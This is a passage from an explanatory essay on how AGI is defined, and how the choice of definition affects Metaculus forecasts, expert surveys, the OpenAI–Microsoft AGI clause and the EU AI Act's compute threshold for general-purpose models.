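One can usually tell the two kinds of dispute apart by imagining that both sides have watched the same system do every task they can think of. If they would still disagree, their dispute is about the threshold or the definition. Feser would still disagree with Chen, and Freschi with anyone who cares only about the skill a system ends up with.

By contrast, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales made a factual prediction. He told Information Age he was confident that someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. A team could settle this by looking for them, much as Legg proposes. Quattrociocchi and colleagues doubt that models keep working when a task changes slightly. That is also a question of fact, and the answer may differ between Astra and the models of early 2026.

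Independent results on Astra are mixed enough that such disputes continue. Live Science reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' tests of customer support and reasoning about long documents. Its hallucination rate on that company's test was 51%, down from its predecessor's 92%, while OpenAI's internal test gave 4.2%. The two tests evidently measure different things, so neither figure alone shows whether Astra can be trusted to write a legal brief.

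The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that the models were astounding but that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had to supervise GPT-5.6, an older OpenAI model, for three hours while it moved his playlists from iTunes to Spotify. He would look for signs of AGI in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. By his rule of thumb, these should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of economic growth, and Astra's release barely moved them. This is a sensible test of whether investors expect much faster growth. But because adoption can be slow, interest rates are better evidence about transformative AI than about AGI.

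### Have the goalposts moved?

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse their critics of moving the goalposts. Mindplex extends Pamela McCorduck's observation about earlier programs to language models, which critics called parrots once the models wrote poems and passed law exams. Forrester makes the same charge against Marcus, who helped develop Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, then turned to the ten tasks when Astra came out. Several of those tasks look more like tests of superintelligence.

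Changing a standard after a machine meets it can be dishonest, but it can also correct a bad test. Suppose a school certifies anyone who passes a written exam as fluent in French, then finds that some of them can't order lunch in French. The school can add a speaking test without raising its standard of fluency, because the written exam measured only part of fluency. If it instead required a published novel in French, it would be raising the standard to one that most French people couldn't meet.

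The dates of the objections help tell these cases apart. Block published his objection to conversation tests in 1981 and French published his in 1990, decades before GPT-4.5 passed one, so they did not invent these objections to avoid admitting defeat. ARC Prize's warning about perfect scores also came before Astra's. Forrester accuses Marcus of abandoning a definition but gets the order wrong, since Marcus and Brundage published their tasks before that definition. Critics can still fairly fault Marcus for choosing the harder of his two standards, though Astra has not been shown to meet either.

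Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the opposite charge, that others have lowered the standard. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that people later redefined it as success on benchmarks or economically useful work. But Gubrud's 1997 definition was already partly about work, and Goertzel and Pennachin wrote in their book that general intelligence did not mean exactly the same thing to all researchers.

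The charge applies more strongly to one step in the *Nature* argument. Chen and colleagues begin with the standard of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but their evidence consists of strong results in several fields, which is a weaker standard. A system could achieve all of those results and still fail at many ordinary tasks, such as learning a colleague's preferences over a few months. They can reasonably prefer the weaker standard, but meeting it does not show that a system meets their original one.

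When critics add a new requirement after a machine passes a test, it also helps to ask how people would do on it. If most adults pass and the machine fails, the old test missed something that people have. Walsh's challenge is of this kind because it concerns things an eight-year-old can do. Most adults would fail a demand for Nobel-calibre discoveries, so a critic who makes it should say that the standard is now exceptional human ability.

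## What changes when a forecast, a contract or a law depends on the definition?

Forecasters, business partners and lawmakers have to fix a definition in advance, whereas people debating whether AGI has arrived can adjust theirs as they go. The choice of definition can shift a forecast by decades or decide who gets paid. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, two descriptions of almost the same achievement received median dates of 2047 and 2116. OpenAI and Microsoft once tied commercial rights to the arrival of AGI, but replaced that condition with calendar dates in 2026. The European Union imposes duties on the makers of "general-purpose" models, which its officials identify mainly by the amount of computation used to train them.

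### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two long-running questions about general AI. The easier one now concerns "weakly general" AI, though its original title, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, had no such qualification. The harder one concerns the "first general AI system", and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies its criteria for users of another forecasting site. Each question has four:

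| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation test | Reliably pass a test of the kind that would win the Loebner competition's silver medal | Reliably pass a two-hour test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on Winograd sentences, where common sense settles what a word like "it" refers to | Average 90% on a question set covering many academic and professional subjects |
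| Problem solving | Reach the 75th percentile of students in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Acting in an environment | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions |
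| Who could do this | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some people |

One system must meet all four criteria. Its parts must be integrated enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe what it sees during a game, so four specialised programs packaged together cannot qualify.

On 26 October 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus were 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI. In July, they had been August 2028 and October 2032. Both dates moved earlier over that period, during which GPT-6 Astra was released, but they were still more than three years apart.

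### Why the weak question is still open

In March 2026 Ethan Mollick, citing a post by Stefan Schubert, suggested that AI had arguably met every criterion for weakly general AI except the Atari game. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), the list credited GPT-4.5 with the imitation test, GPT-3 with the Winograd sentences and GPT-4 with the exam, but the question requires a single model to meet all the criteria.

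A newer model might well do all three, but this would be hard to prove because the criteria allow fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, which developers rarely publish. The imitation test is also stricter than Jones and Bergen's, whose judges mostly made small talk. Metaculus's administrators have interpreted the Loebner criterion as a test with reasonably well-informed judges who try to expose the machine. The Loebner competition is unlikely to settle whether a model passes. Metaculus's *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) closed in March 2025 with the result "Ambiguous".

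The Atari criterion is odd in another way. A player of Montezuma's Revenge collects keys and avoids traps, and can finish the first level after visiting only 15 of its 24 rooms, according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026). A system that simply played well would therefore have no reason to visit the other nine. Programs designed for exploration do find them all, but slowly. In *TopoExplore* (2026), two such programs reached the last room in 60% and 62% of runs, and the successful runs took a median of 43 million and 42 million frames. At the console's 60 frames a second, 42 million frames come to

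$$\frac{42{,}000{,}000}{60\times 3600}\approx 194\text{ hours},$$

nearly twice the limit. These programs can't sit a mathematics exam either.

GPT-6 Astra learnt dozens of unfamiliar games efficiently, so a current model may be able to explore the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge in time. But it had unlimited time to think before each move in those games, while Montezuma's Revenge runs in real time. The question stays open until somebody demonstrates a qualifying system or a developer credibly states that its system qualifies. In a dispute, the question's author and two experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

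Some of the forecasters' doubt seems to be about this verdict rather than future progress. The lower quartile of the October forecast was 23 September 2026, which had already passed. The official date will be the day a system and its abilities became public, even if the judges approve it much later. The forecasters as a group therefore gave about a one in four chance that a qualifying system had already appeared, though part of that may come from forecasts that nobody had updated.

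The history of the median also supports this. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the median was 2050 in early 2020 and later October 2042, then fell to January 2026 within about a year. January 2026 passed without a qualifying announcement. Between August 2025 and June 2026, the Metaculus median moved 14 months later, from April 2027 to June 2028. Models improved a great deal in that time, so it is unlikely that greater pessimism about what AI could do explains the change alone.

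### What the harder question adds

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) includes an imitation test among its criteria. The test lasts two hours, like the interviews in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, and the judges have instructions to be difficult. One successful demonstration is enough if Metaculus considers the test well designed. The median forecast for this question was July 2032 in August 2025. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) asks only about a similar achievement, and its median was May 2029 in October 2025. The two questions attracted different forecasters, but the comparison suggests that people expect the other criteria, or the need for one system to meet all of them, to add about three years.

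The model car is the most likely cause. Leading models already do very well on written questions and programming problems, but assembling the car requires robotic skill, which most definitions of AGI leave out. Under this question, a machine that could do the work of every lawyer, programmer and physicist would not count as a general AI if it couldn't assemble the car. The 2030 median is therefore probably too late as a forecast for office work.

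The criteria have also changed a little. The earlier wording required a 90% average across the question set and at least 75% in every subject, but the version in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, copied in March 2026, requires only the average. If the set has 57 subjects, a system could score 30% in one and still average 90% by scoring just over 91% in the rest. The change makes little difference to the forecast until a system builds the car, but it removes a rule that would have excluded a system with such uneven scores.

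### Every task or every occupation?

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. In its 2023 survey, it asked one group to forecast high-level machine intelligence, which Grace and colleagues define as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. It asked another group to forecast full automation of labour, meaning machines doing every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Sarma and colleagues give the median forecasts as 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

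The survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both tasks and occupations. This weakens the partial explanation that the two forecasts differ by 69 years because full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Perhaps respondents thought of short, separate jobs when they read "task" and of a surgeon's whole working life when they read "occupation". Whatever the reason, the wording had a larger effect on the forecasts than most people's disagreements about AI.

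The median answers also moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047 for tasks and from 2164 to 2116 for occupations. Sarma and colleagues report that the way a survey frames the question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. These medians are therefore good evidence that researchers' expectations have moved earlier, but poor evidence for any particular year.

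### Disagreement about progress and about the target

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, uses a more demanding definition of AGI than most. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. DeepMind's Competent level requires only 50th-percentile performance on most tasks. The median expert in the Institute's survey gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens.

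People who quote "2050" often drop that assumption. Half of the 80% falls before 2050, so the answers imply a chance of roughly

$$0.8\times 0.5=40\%$$

that AGI in this sense will exist by then. The date at which the chance reaches one half is later.

Different definitions of AGI could explain some or all of the 20-year gap between the Institute's and Metaculus's forecasts. Suppose two people both expect machines to outperform a strong professional in 60% of desk jobs by 2030, 90% by 2038 and all of them by 2050. If one person's definition requires this in "most" desk jobs and the other's requires it in "every" one, the first will forecast AGI for 2030 at the latest and the second for 2050, although they agree about progress. Requiring "every" job makes the date depend on the last job in which machines outperform professionals, which might be an unusual one that few people thought about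 when they answered.

Measuring how much forecasters disagree about progress requires holding the definition fixed. The Institute's superforecasters (its name for people with excellent records on shorter-term questions) gave a conditional median of 2047 for the same definition, only three years from the experts' median. On Metaculus's harder question, the middle half of the forecast in October ran from March 2028 to October 2036. That range of more than eight years, under one set of criteria, is wider than the gap between the two questions' medians. It combines each forecaster's own uncertainty with differences between forecasters, but it shows that an agreed definition would leave a lot unresolved. Sarma and colleagues similarly conclude that people with the same training, in the same organisation and with the same data often still disagree about dates.

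Statements from inside OpenAI are harder to sort this way. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports three made within ten days around Astra's release. Sam Altman said the company was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said it was 80% of the way there, and Greg Brockman welcomed people to the AGI era. All three presumably had access to much the same results, so they probably differ on what counts as AGI.

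### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a lot of money depended on whether OpenAI achieved AGI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and had committed $13 billion in total by 2023, in return for rights to use its technology. OpenAI insisted that if its board declared that the company had achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its rights to technology developed after that. This was meant to keep something so important from becoming one company's property. Huxiu reports that the contract did not clearly define AGI.

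| Version | Effect of AGI on Microsoft | What settled whether AGI had arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Original clause | Lost rights to later technology | A declaration by OpenAI's board |
| 2023, as reported | Lost exclusive rights | A system able to generate about $100 billion in profit |
| October 2025 | Lost its share of OpenAI's revenue, among other things | OpenAI's declaration, checked by independent experts |
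| April 2026 | None: the licence runs to 2032 and the revenue share to 2030 | Nothing |

The profit threshold made the clause easier to apply, because accountants can measure profit, but it is a poor measure of general intelligence. As with Suleyman's test, competition between equally capable systems could keep the profits from each below the threshold, while a company with a popular but narrow product could reach it without building anything general. The threshold also gave Microsoft a reason to hope that a very capable system would be unprofitable for a while.

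The two companies announced the expert panel in October 2025, in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. Under the new terms, Microsoft's licence to models and products ran to 2032 and covered models built after AGI, so a declaration of AGI could no longer end its access to them. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, however, still lasted only until the panel confirmed AGI. The panel meant that OpenAI could no longer gain by declaring AGI early. But independent experts still need a definition to apply, and those who debated Chen and colleagues' commentary in *Nature* could not agree on one. In February 2026 the companies jointly stated that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged.

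Two months later OpenAI and Microsoft removed the trigger from their agreement. Under the original clause, a formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI's board would have immediately ended some of Microsoft's rights. When reporters asked Brockman in September 2026 whether he was formally announcing AGI, he replied that the term no longer had any connection to the agreement and had become more of a mission or a spiritual concept. By then an executive could claim AGI without any contractual consequence, which is one reason to read such claims less closely than in 2024.

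The dates give both companies certainty because nobody can dispute whether a date has passed, but they don't serve the clause's original purpose. If OpenAI built a system in 2028 that met even the strictest definition of AGI, Microsoft would keep its licence for four more years. If nobody had built one by 2032, the licence would still end.

### How European law recognises generality

The EU's AI Act, unlike the American order on "Super Intelligence", separates general models from other AI. It defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This requires much less than AGI, since the Act does not compare the model with people. Anyone who puts a model that meets this definition on the European market must, among other duties, document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying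 with copyright law.

"Significant" is as vague as DeepMind's "most". The European Commission, which enforces these duties, gave a more practical rule in its guidelines of July 2025. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than $10^{23}$ arithmetical operations to train it and it can produce language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. For a typical language model, one can estimate the operations $C$ from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of tokens $D$ in the training data:

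$$C\approx 6ND$$

A developer can do this calculation before training starts. Two officials who do it will get nearly the same answer, a closer agreement than one can expect from two people grading Hendrycks and colleagues' test battery.

The rule works less well as a test of generality. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about $3.2\times10^{23}$ operations and puts it above the threshold. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, falls below the threshold because it had 7 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, or about $8.4\times10^{22}$ operations. Yet on the set of academic and professional questions that Metaculus uses for general AI, the Llama model scored about 45% and GPT-3 about 44%. As training methods improve, developers will be able to train equally general models with less computation, so more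 of those models will fall below a fixed threshold.

The list of outputs excludes some narrow models that would count as general-purpose on training compute alone. A chess program could use ten times the threshold in training and still not qualify, because it produces only moves. A speech-to-text program is a harder case because it produces language. The Commission handles this by treating the rule as an indication. A model above the threshold does not count as general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model below it can count if it is unusually general.

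These exceptions bring the rule closer to the Act's definition of generality, but they also restore the original uncertainty. The developer of a small, versatile model cannot rely on the figure alone and has to judge whether the model's range of tasks is "significant". A standard test of many abilities would be a more direct way to decide this. But the developer would learn the result only after paying for the training, and could avoid the duties by leaving an ability out of the model or hiding it during the test.
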